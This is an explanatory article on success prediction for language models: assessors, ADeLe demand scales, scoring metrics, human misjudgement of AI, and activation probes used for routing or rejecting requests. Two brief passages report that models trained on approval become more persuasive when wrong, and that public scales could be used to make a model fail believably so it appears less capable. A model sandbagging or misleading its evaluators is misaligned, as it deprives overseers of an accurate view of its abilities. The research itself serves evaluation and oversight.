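# Using predicted success to route requests between AI models and to reject them in advance

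## Deciding before the model runs

Success prediction means estimating how likely an AI model is to handle a particular request well, before the model answers it. A program called the predictor makes the estimate. A company that offers language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which reply to text with text) can use it to choose which model gets a request, to decide which kinds of request a model should take on, or to reject a request when failure, cost or harm looks likely. Most of the measurements concern language models and are only a few years old, but the decision theory behind them dates from the 1950s.

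In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave several families of models a request containing a paragraph of medical notes on a retired naval officer. It asks for his prescribed drugs, in alphabetical order and without repeats. The notes name three drugs that he takes, some under two names. They also mention aspirin, to which he is severely allergic, and metformin, which once caused him a life-threatening reaction. A careless answer would list those too. On the study's difficulty scale, which is based on what people expect of each other, the average person would fail this request about 65% of the time.

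A clinic's software that receives the request has roughly four options: run a cheap model, run a stronger and more expensive one, pass the notes to a pharmacist, or decline. The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and how likely each model is to make one on these notes.

### What an average leaves out

Developers usually publish a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Suppose the cheap model gets 80% of such list-making requests right and the strong one 90%. With only these figures, each model has the same estimated chance of success on every request, so the same option is best for all of them, unless a mistake would do more harm on some requests than on others. A clear list of three drugs and a complicated medical history are then handled the same way. If the strong model is the best option, the clinic pays for it on thousands of requests that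 the cheap one would have handled, and still gives it the few that only a pharmacist should handle.

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, each of which succeeds in 62.5% of conditions. Car A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on how thick the fog is. Predicting whether C or D will succeed requires knowing both. The successes of E and F are not a simple function of road and fog, if they follow a pattern at all. Car A's owner can look at a map before setting out and take the train if the route is too winding, but car F's owner can't tell which trips to avoid, even though the car is just as good on average.

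A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone does not make a model useful. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of a language model and a predictor, scores the two together so that a model cannot score well just by failing predictably.

### Before the answer or after it

The predictor only needs to recognise the sort of notes on which the model makes mistakes, not produce the drug list itself. Researchers often train it on the model's past test results, and a predictor trained this way is called an assessor. A small program may be enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which small language models predicted the results of larger ones on certain tasks.

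The clinic could also run the cheap model first and check the list it returns before deciding whether to keep it. A second model could judge the list, the clinic could compare several answers to the same request, or a pharmacist could take a quick look. Predicting success before there is any output is called anticipative, and it has different strengths from checking the output afterwards.

A checker has access to both the request and the answer, so it should do at least as well as an equally capable predictor that has only the request. If metformin is on the list, the checker can find the mistake. Many services also run their models with some randomness, so the same request can succeed one time and fail the next. An anticipative predictor can at best give the odds of success, while a checker evaluates the answer the model actually gave.

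However, the checker can act only after the model has run. By then the clinic has paid for the run and waited for it, and if the model fails, the clinic must pay and wait again. If the model drives a car, or sends emails and deletes files, it may already have done harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that an answer can mislead whoever judges it, which is another reason not to show it to the predictor. They cite evidence that training on human approval makes models more persuasive when they are wrong.

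Some predictors fall between deciding before the model runs and checking its answer afterward. PredictaBoard bars predictors from using the model's output but lets them use its activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes the request. Reading the activations takes some computation because part of the model has to run, though it hasn't produced an answer yet. A service can also combine the two approaches, using a predictor to reject requests the model will probably fail and a checker to review the answers to the rest.

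### How to score a predictor

A predictor can be good in two different ways. It can rank likely successes above likely failures, and its percentages can match how often the model succeeds. In an invented example that shows the difference, a predictor gives six out of ten requests a 0.9 chance of success, and the model succeeds on five of those six. It gives the other four a 0.4 chance, and the model succeeds on one.

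AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ordering. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The example has six successes and four failures, so there are 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher estimate in 15 pairs, the two are tied in eight, and the failure has the higher estimate in one. The AUROC is therefore (15 + 8/2)/24, or 0.79. A score of 0.5 is no better than blind guessing.

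Calibration is how closely the estimates match the observed success rates. The model succeeded on 83% of the requests with an estimate of 0.9, a gap of about 0.07, and on 25% of those with an estimate of 0.4, a gap of 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.10.

The Brier score reacts to both qualities. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities,

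Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the estimate for request i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The example scores 0.17. The table sets it beside two other predictors on the same ten requests, one that repeats the overall success rate of 0.6 every time, and one that halves all of the original estimates.

| Estimates | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
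| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 for every request | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.45 and 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The constant predictor, which forecasts the benchmark average for every request, has no calibration error but is useless for choosing between requests. Halving the estimates preserves their order, so AUROC does not change, but the Brier score becomes slightly worse than the constant predictor's. The halved estimates are still good enough for ranking requests, but not for deciding to act whenever the chance of failure exceeds 10%.

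*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the outcomes are. Resolution, the extent to which the estimates separate groups with different success rates, lowers the score, and poor reliability, or miscalibration, raises it. In the example, the score is 0.24 − 0.082 + 0.012 = 0.17. The improvement over the constant forecast comes from separating the two groups, and miscalibration slightly reduces it.

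A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because uncertainty is part of the score. Predicting 50% every time always scores 0.25. Predicting the true base rate ȳ every time scores ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.24 for a model that succeeds 60% of the time and only about 0.15 for one that succeeds 82% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore also reports a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's Brier score to that of the base rate. In an illustration from PredictaBoard, system A has an accuracy of 0.66 and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132, while system B has an accuracy of 0.5 and its assessor scores 0.029. The skill scores are about 0.41 and 0.88, so system B's owner can tell much better when to use it, even though it is the weaker model.

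A perfect Brier score of 0 may also be unattainable. Zhou and colleagues work out the case in which success is random, with a probability of 0.7 on every run. Even a predictor that correctly gives 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, described a recognition system that could reject a character instead of guessing at it. In 1970 he analysed how many errors such a system avoids for each extra rejection. His rule weighs the harm of an error against the harm of a rejection. In 2004 Cèsar Ferri, Peter Flach and José Hernández-Orallo proposed delegating classifiers. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this as a method in which a first classifier passes difficult cases to a specialised one. Modern routing between language models works in much the same way.

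Both of these designs base the decision on the confidence of the classifier that does the work, so that classifier has to run first. In 2022, Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Fernando Martínez-Plumed proposed using a separate model, called an assessor, to make the judgement. They observed that evaluators lose detail when they reduce test results to averages. An assessor is trained on the same results, and it takes a description of an AI system and of a new problem and returns the probability of each outcome. They wanted every deployed system to have one.

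### Why users cannot simply judge for themselves

These prediction systems would be unnecessary if users had a good sense of when the model will get a request right. People have this sense about each other. *Human Learning about AI*, by the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), tests whether it carries over to AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ChatGPT 3.5 and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT solved it, and ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Then 911 other participants, paid according to their accuracy, estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems. Their estimates fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who fail the problem.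 ChatGPT's real success rate fell by about 1 point, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. People assume that what is hard for a person is hard for the machine, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection.

The participants' estimates explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. A separate group predicted how other people would do, and their estimates explained 39% of the variation in the share of people who solved each problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because such averages are easier to explain than a single right or wrong answer, but 0.2% is still close to nothing.

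Guesses like these can easily get a worse Brier score than repeating 82% for every problem, which would score about 0.15 (lower is better). A person whose guesses alternate between 100% and 64%, averaging 82% but unrelated to the results, would score 0.18, and a person who always guesses 50% would score 0.25. Of the estimates participants gave for ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%.

Even with feedback, many people do not learn the best way to route problems. In a further experiment, participants acted as the router, assigning 60 problems one at a time to a person or to the AI and seeing after each whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the problems that people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy, which gives the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, succeeds 72% of the time. When the AI had a name and a chatty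 manner, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% ended up giving the AI everything. When the same AI was presented as a plain "black box", 73% found the policy and 15% gave the AI everything. The groups were small, with just under 60 people each, but the direction of the difference fits the theory that people who see the AI succeed on hard problems conclude it must be better at easy ones too.

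Other experiments had similar results. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a test in which people did barely better than chance at predicting when GPT-4 would be right.

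Users can't rely on catching wrong answers afterwards instead of predicting them, according to the *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues, which is also the source of the medical notes. The study covered 32 models up to GPT-4 on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-handling tasks like the drug list. In one part, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said that they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct, and they did not become more suspicious as the questions got harder. The model seldom erred, and people seldom missed its errors, only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both quick to check. Wrong answers have also become harder to spot, because early models often produced something that was no answer at all, while later ones, after training to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong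 answer.

These participants were mostly not experts, and a pharmacist would presumably do better with the drug list. The models are also old by now. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer systems, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen.

The models in the *Nature* study failed more often on questions that people consider difficult, and the correlation was high for nearly all the models, which seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. The range of questions probably accounts for much of the difference. School mathematics covers a narrow range of difficulty, whereas Zhou and colleagues went from one-digit sums to sums of 100 digits, and from basic science to graduate-level chemistry. Over a range that wide, human difficulty is a usable signal. But the models still failed some of the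 easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Human judgments of difficulty may therefore work better as one input to a trained predictor, which can learn from a model's test results how much weight to give them, than as the basis for the decision.

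## Predicting success from the request

An assessor learns from a model's past test results which requests the model tends to fail. This is ordinary machine learning, and the clinic with the drug lists could train an assessor with a few thousand old medical notes and the correct list for each.

### Building an assessor

The clinic first runs the model on all the notes, compares each answer with the correct list, and labels it 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Then it describes each request by a set of numbers called features. These could be the length of the notes and the number of drugs they mention, or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Next, the clinic fits a classifier, a program that turns the features into a probability of success. Finally, it compares those probabilities with the results on notes it didn't use for fitting.

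Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, write the fitting step as a search for the parameters φ that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(h_φ(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ).

Here pᵢ is a request, f(pᵢ) its features, h_φ the classifier and zᵢ the label. The loss ℓ grows as the classifier's estimate moves away from the label. They split the tested requests into three parts, one for fitting the classifier, one for choosing between versions of it and one for the final check. If the clinic fitted and checked the classifier on the same notes, a classifier that had only memorised the labels would look perfect.

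Notes from the model's own training data are also unsuitable, because a model can reproduce a memorised answer however hard the question is. Suppose it gets 95% of the notes in its training data right, but only 70% of fresh ones. An assessor fitted to the memorised notes will predict 95% success on fresh notes too, and it will have few failures from which to learn what makes a note difficult. Keeping some notes back for the final check does not reveal the problem, because the model has memorised those as well. Developers often keep their training data secret, so the clinic's safest choice is notes that have never been public.

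### The choice of loss

The loss function determines what the assessor's estimates mean. Suppose the model succeeds on 70% of requests with the same features. If the loss is the absolute difference between estimate and label, the expected loss of an estimate p is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the assessor minimizes its loss by predicting certain success, even though 30% of these requests fail.

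If the true success rate is 0.7 and the estimate is p, the average squared loss is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7. The logarithmic loss, which is −log p after a success and −log(1 − p) after a failure, is also smallest on average at p = 0.7. Either is suitable if the estimate has to work as a probability, but logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. When an estimate of 0.99 is followed by a failure, the squared loss is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the estimate approaches 1.

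An assessor sometimes does better when it is trained on a different measure from the one used to judge it. *What Should an AI Assessor Optimise For?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) tested this on twenty prediction problems with tabular data. Training on a more informative measure and converting the predictions afterwards did not help in general, but some substitutions did. For example, training on the logarithmic score helped assessors do well on the quadratic score, the family to which the Brier score belongs. None of the problems involved language models, so for them the logarithmic loss is only a sensible default.

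### ADeLe's scales

The choice of features matters a great deal, especially for requests unlike those in the tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes each question by how much it demands of whoever answers it. The system is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand or anything beyond). As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so nearly everyone can answer one at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000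 at level 5. Using the same rule for every scale is meant to make a 4 in chemistry comparable with a 4 in logic.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a blind guess fails. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and close to 100 for a good open question.

The table gives the levels for one question in the study, an evidently medical one about a 58-year-old man.

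| Scale | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular things in the text | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding the text | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what does not | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring one's own line of thought | 2 |
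| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe or want | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules and drawing conclusions | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Working out positions and physical effects | 0 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering | 5 |
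| Customary everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science | 2 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology | 4 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | History, psychology, literature | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the question is to have appeared before | 3 |
| Volume | How long a competent person needs | 2 |

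Many people could understand this question, but very few know enough medicine to answer it. The drug-list request would presumably get a different profile, with less specialist knowledge and more attention required, because the notes already contain the names and the task is to pick out the right ones.

Rating thousands of questions on 18 scales by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each scale, they gave GPT-4o the question and a description of the levels, with three example questions per level. It reasoned step by step and then gave a rating. To check these ratings, five of the study's authors rated 50 questions for each scale and discussed those on which they differed by two or more levels. Agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Raters who had not helped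 write the scales might agree with GPT-4o less.

Zhou and colleagues list some of GPT-4o's mistakes in the supplement to the *Nature* version. For example, GPT-4o gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 4 for applied science, while the human raters gave it 0, presumably because it is plain biology.

### The questions and the models

The ADeLe questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including olympiad mathematics, law school admission tests, chemistry, medical calculations and date arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and used only tasks with answers that a language model could check against a reference. They started with 21,996 questions and kept 16,108, after removing those that GPT-4o considered ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the benchmark, and those on which the automatic graders disagreed.

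Fifteen models answered these questions. The weakest, an early OpenAI model called Babbage-002, got 10% right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers, and a manual check of 100 grades found 98 correct.

The questions come from public benchmarks, so some may have been in the models' training data. The atypicality scale partly addresses this by letting an assessor learn that a model does better on questions it was probably trained on. However, an estimate of how common a question looks does not prove that it was in the training data.

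### How well the scales predict success

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 19 numbers. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the number for logical reasoning is above 3.

They compared it with two assessors that use the wording of the question. One is also a random forest, but its features are the average of the question's GloVe embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent individual words. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success directly from the text.

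The test on familiar data uses new questions from tasks in the assessor's training data. For the other two tests, Zhou and colleagues left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of training. The table shows AUROC, with ECE in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar data | New tasks | New benchmarks | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 numbers | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |
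| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) | 160 seconds on the same processor |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) | 300 hours on one graphics processor |

On familiar data, ADeLe's numbers rank questions as well as a fine-tuned LLaMA that reads the full text, and they give more accurate probabilities. The differences grow as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, LLaMA's probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for ADeLe's.

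These figures are from the 2025 preprint. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report AUROCs for ADeLe of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, unchanged to two decimal places. The ECE on new tasks and new benchmarks rose by 0.002 or less.

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, the largest of the Meta models in the study. This figure is probably the AUROC on familiar data, which is 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the LLaMA model. On new tasks, their AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC is also a different measure from accuracy, so a predictor that always forecasts success for o1 is right 84% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

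### Why the scores fall

The assessor based on word embeddings is slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, and its AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.40. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, which are patterns that hold in the training questions but not elsewhere. For example, a model might usually fail questions containing chemical names in a test on designing molecules, but answer such questions correctly in an easier science exam.

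Testing on a benchmark that was held out of training may also push a weak assessor below 0.5. If the held-out benchmark is easy, the remaining training questions are harder on average, and an assessor that finds no useful signal in the new questions will give them estimates that are too low. Holding out a hard benchmark has the opposite effect. When the results are pooled, the easy benchmarks therefore have lower estimates than the hard ones.

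ADeLe's decline is smaller, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in their questions. The benchmarks often overlap little in what they demand, so leaving one out can remove nearly every example of some combination of demand levels. Very hard questions are also scarce, and the best models still answer a fair share of those at level 5, which leaves few failures for an assessor to learn from. Zhou and colleagues expect that better coverage would make predictions as good for new tasks as for familiar ones, but this is still a hypothesis. A company also cannot make its users send only the kinds of request that its tests covered well.

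ADeLe's AUROC declines most for models that reason at length before they answer. For o1, it falls from 0.85 on familiar data to 0.71 on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned LLaMA reaches 0.70. For GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.83, while the fine-tuned LLaMA falls to 0.74. Most leading models now reason at length, and the version of o1 in the study dates from December 2024. The ranking advantage of demand scales is therefore least certain for the models that people actually use. Even for o1, however, ADeLe is much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015 against 0.095 for the fine-tuned LLaMA.

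Another reason to be careful with the 0.84 is that it comes from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. An assessor that could only tell date arithmetic from olympiad mathematics, and knew the average success rate on each, would still put many pairs in the right order. The clinic sends one kind of request, and ranking its notes against each other is probably harder.

Zhou and colleagues argue that their scores are, if anything, too low, because grading and annotation mistakes add noise that no assessor could predict. Some of the models' answers also vary randomly, and two phrasings of a question can get the same demand levels but different results. But they had removed the questions that were hardest to grade, which a company also has to deal with.

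### Which of the numbers matter

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeat the experiment with fewer features. Unguessability, atypicality and volume have little to do with ability, yet on their own they give an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar data. So a good part of the predictability of success on benchmarks comes from how long and unusual the questions are and how easy the answers are to guess. On new benchmarks, these three features reach only 0.64, while the other 16 reach 0.73, nearly as much as the full set.

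Six scales are almost enough to predict success: unguessability, abstraction, logical reasoning, formal science, identifying relevant information and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Predictions based on them score 0.81 on familiar data and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The useful scales differ between families of models, so a short list that works for today's model may not suit the next one. Logical reasoning is the second most important feature for the LLaMA models but is not among the top ten for a family of small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

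The simplest alternative is to ask GPT-4o to rate a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and use only that rating. This gives 0.73 on familiar data and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the rating does about as well as the fine-tuned LLaMA, which had 300 hours of training. General difficulty seems to carry over between benchmarks much better than patterns in the wording do.

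GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. This does not seem to be because it also rated the questions, since it remained the most predictable when two other models did the rating. The average AUROC on familiar data was 0.84 with ratings from either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and 0.80 with ratings from the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Comparing demands with abilities

The same scales can measure a model's abilities. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale, plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%. LLaMA-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions selected for that scale at level 4.3, and more at lower levels.

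A prediction can then come from a formula, with no classifier to train. If aᵢ is the model's ability on scale i and dᵢ the question's demand, σ(aᵢ − dᵢ) is the chance of success on that scale alone, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Zhou and colleagues combine the 18 results with g, the chance of a lucky guess, in a generalised mean:

S = [(Σᵢ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is the ordinary average. A smaller r gives more weight to the scales on which the model falls short. The best value they tried, r = 0.25, gave an AUROC of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.11, which is clearly worse than the random forest.

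Averaging can hide a shortage in one ability that would probably make a model fail. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They expect the model to fail because the second demand is far above the second ability. The formula gives chances of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88 on the four scales. Without guessing, the combined estimate with r = 0.25 is still 0.57, because the high chances on the other three scales offset the low one. A decision tree can learn to predict failure when a single demand is too high.

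### Readable features or cheap ones

The four seconds of training for ADeLe don't include rating the questions. The test questions need rating only once, and the ratings work for every model. But a new request needs its own ratings before the assessor can make a prediction. This takes 18 calls to GPT-4o, each limited to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of output, for a maximum of 18,000 tokens per request. The models in the study were limited to 2,000 tokens per answer, or 16,384 for reasoning models. Predicting whether a cheap model will succeed could therefore easily cost more than running it.

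A smaller rater or fewer scales would cost less. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the rater, the AUROC is 0.76 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. But the rater still has to write out its reasoning for each scale, whereas the fine-tuned version of the same model reads the request once and returns a probability. A company that handles millions of familiar requests would probably do better with the fine-tuned model, since the two approaches rank familiar requests equally well and the 300 hours of training are spread over all of them. The company could also recalibrate the probabilities on recent results. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's own activations, is another inexpensive option if the company can access them.

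Embeddings take even less computation, and the comparison with ADeLe may understate how well they can predict success because it used GloVe. GloVe dates from 2014 and has one fixed list of numbers per word, so averaging the lists loses word order. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer embeddings, which represent a whole text, predicted success on familiar data better than older word embeddings did. It is less clear whether they would predict success well on ADeLe's new benchmarks, because all the assessors in that study became much weaker on unfamiliar data.

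Readable features let people check the reasons for an estimate, which an embedding does not. If an assessor gives the 58-year-old man's question a low estimate, someone can look at the levels, see that medical knowledge is the obstacle and check whether the rating is sensible. Readable levels also let a company state in plain words which requests it will not give to a model. These benefits could justify the extra calls for a clinic, where a person has to answer for the decision, but they would matter less to a service that only wants to save money on chat.

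Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest developer could use public scales to make a model fail in a believable pattern, so that it appears less capable than it is.

### When the model changes

Each assessor described so far predicts success for only one model. When the clinic switches to a new model, it can reuse the correct lists and the features, but it has to run the model on its test notes, grade the answers to get new labels and fit a new assessor. Zhou and colleagues estimate that running all of ADeLe's questions on a large model takes hundreds or thousands of hours on a graphics processor. A reduced set of 6,179 questions, from which they removed most near-duplicates, gives almost the same ability profiles with about a third of the computation. The clinic may not be able to choose when to switch, because companies such as OpenAI retire old versions.

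Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo try to avoid most of this work with a general assessor, which covers many models at once. It needs features of the model as well as of the request. Developers often keep a model's size and training data secret, so Pacchiardi and colleagues instead describe each model by its results on a small set of about 100 reference questions, recorded as a list of ones and zeros.

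To train the general assessor, they use older models with results on a large set of questions. Every pair of a model and a question is one example. Its features are the model's list of reference results, g(mⱼ), together with the question's own features, and its label is whether that model got that question right:

Σⱼ Σᵢ ℓ(h_φ(g(mⱼ), f(pᵢ)), zⱼᵢ).

A new model only has to answer the reference questions. If its results resemble those of certain older models, the assessor can predict similar successes and failures on other requests. Only the reference questions need known answers.

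Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this on HELM-Lite, which has published results for 30 models from various developers, and on KindsOfReasoning, their own compilation of 22 datasets. On the latter, they ran OpenAI's instruction-following models up to a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. On familiar data, the general assessor did about as well as assessors trained on each model's full results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried, so the clinic could pick 100 of its notes at random. On unfamiliar data, all the methods did worse, and none was consistently best.

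Sharing one assessor among several models reduces testing but does not improve prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a single ADeLe assessor on the results of all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra feature. It had 15 times as much data as each separate assessor, but its AUROC was the same on familiar data and new tasks and slightly lower on new benchmarks. The name also doesn't help the assessor predict the results of a model missing from its training data. The reference questions solve this problem.

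Using a general assessor means assuming that a new model will fail in ways that older models have. That assumption is reasonable for an update to a familiar model but riskier for the first model of a new kind. Both collections predate the reasoning models, which turned out to have a different pattern of strengths. The clinic could use a general assessor on the day it switches, grade a sample of the new model's answers as they come in, and train a separate assessor once it has enough graded answers.

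## Predicting success from activations and self-estimates

Two kinds of predictor have information about what a model does with a request, unlike an assessor that works only from the request's wording. One reads the model's activations while the model processes the request, and the other is the model itself, asked how likely it is to succeed.

### What happens before the first word

Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through its layers in order. Each layer adds to every list, using the lists of earlier tokens, so the last token's list can carry information about the whole prompt. The model computes its first output token from that list. This stage, called prefill, is fast because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, whereas each later token of the answer needs its own pass.

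A linear probe takes the list h at one layer and one position, multiplies each number by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)).

If h had only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.2, and the weights were 2 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.4 and the probability 0.60. Real lists have a thousand numbers or more. The clinic could fit the weights as it would fit an assessor, using h as the features. The best weights minimise

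Σᵢ ℓ(σ(w · hᵢ), zᵢ) + α‖w‖²,

where zᵢ is again the label and ℓ the logarithmic loss. The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise a few hundred results. The model itself does not change.

### Probes on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted such probes to small Qwen models for mathematics and code, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort. The mathematics problems ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to the American contests AMC and AIME, and the programming problems came from LiveCodeBench. For each model, the researchers tried every layer and the last few positions, which hold the marker that opens the model's turn, and kept the combination that did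 best on held-out problems. They then improved calibration with Platt scaling, which rescales the sums using two more fitted numbers.

On 5,000 MATH problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B predicted whether the most common of five answers was right with an AUROC of 0.85. A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 0.76, and one using only the length of the problem reached 0.68. The activations therefore add information, but the wording already supplies much of the signal. This is even clearer for code, where word counts scored 0.86 against the probe's 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and slightly beat the probe for the DeepSeek model, 0.83 to 0.81.

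The forecast also depends on the decoding policy, which determines how the model picks its tokens and how the service picks its answer. The probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 0.84 over three mathematics tests when the model always chose its most likely token, and 0.76 when the answer was chosen by a vote over five random attempts. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that removing the randomness makes success easier to predict. However, the probe scored 0.84 on MATH under both policies, and most of the difference in the averages comes from 30 AIME problems, of which the model solved two without randomness.

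The same 30 problems distort the result for reasoning effort. The average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while accuracy rises. The table shows the results for each test.

| Test (number of problems) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AMC (2,975), not in the average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
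| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

At high effort the model failed only two of the AIME problems, so the 0.38 is based on just 56 pairs, each matching a success with a failure. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The decline on AMC is much better evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance, though evidently not for every kind of problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small neural network recovers most of the loss at high effort, with an average of 0.76, but its advantage also comes entirely from AIME.

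Like assessors, probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar problems. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, a probe fitted on GSM8K scored 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.86 for one fitted on MATH. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the drop was smaller, from 0.85 to 0.79.

### What is hard for people and what is hard for the model

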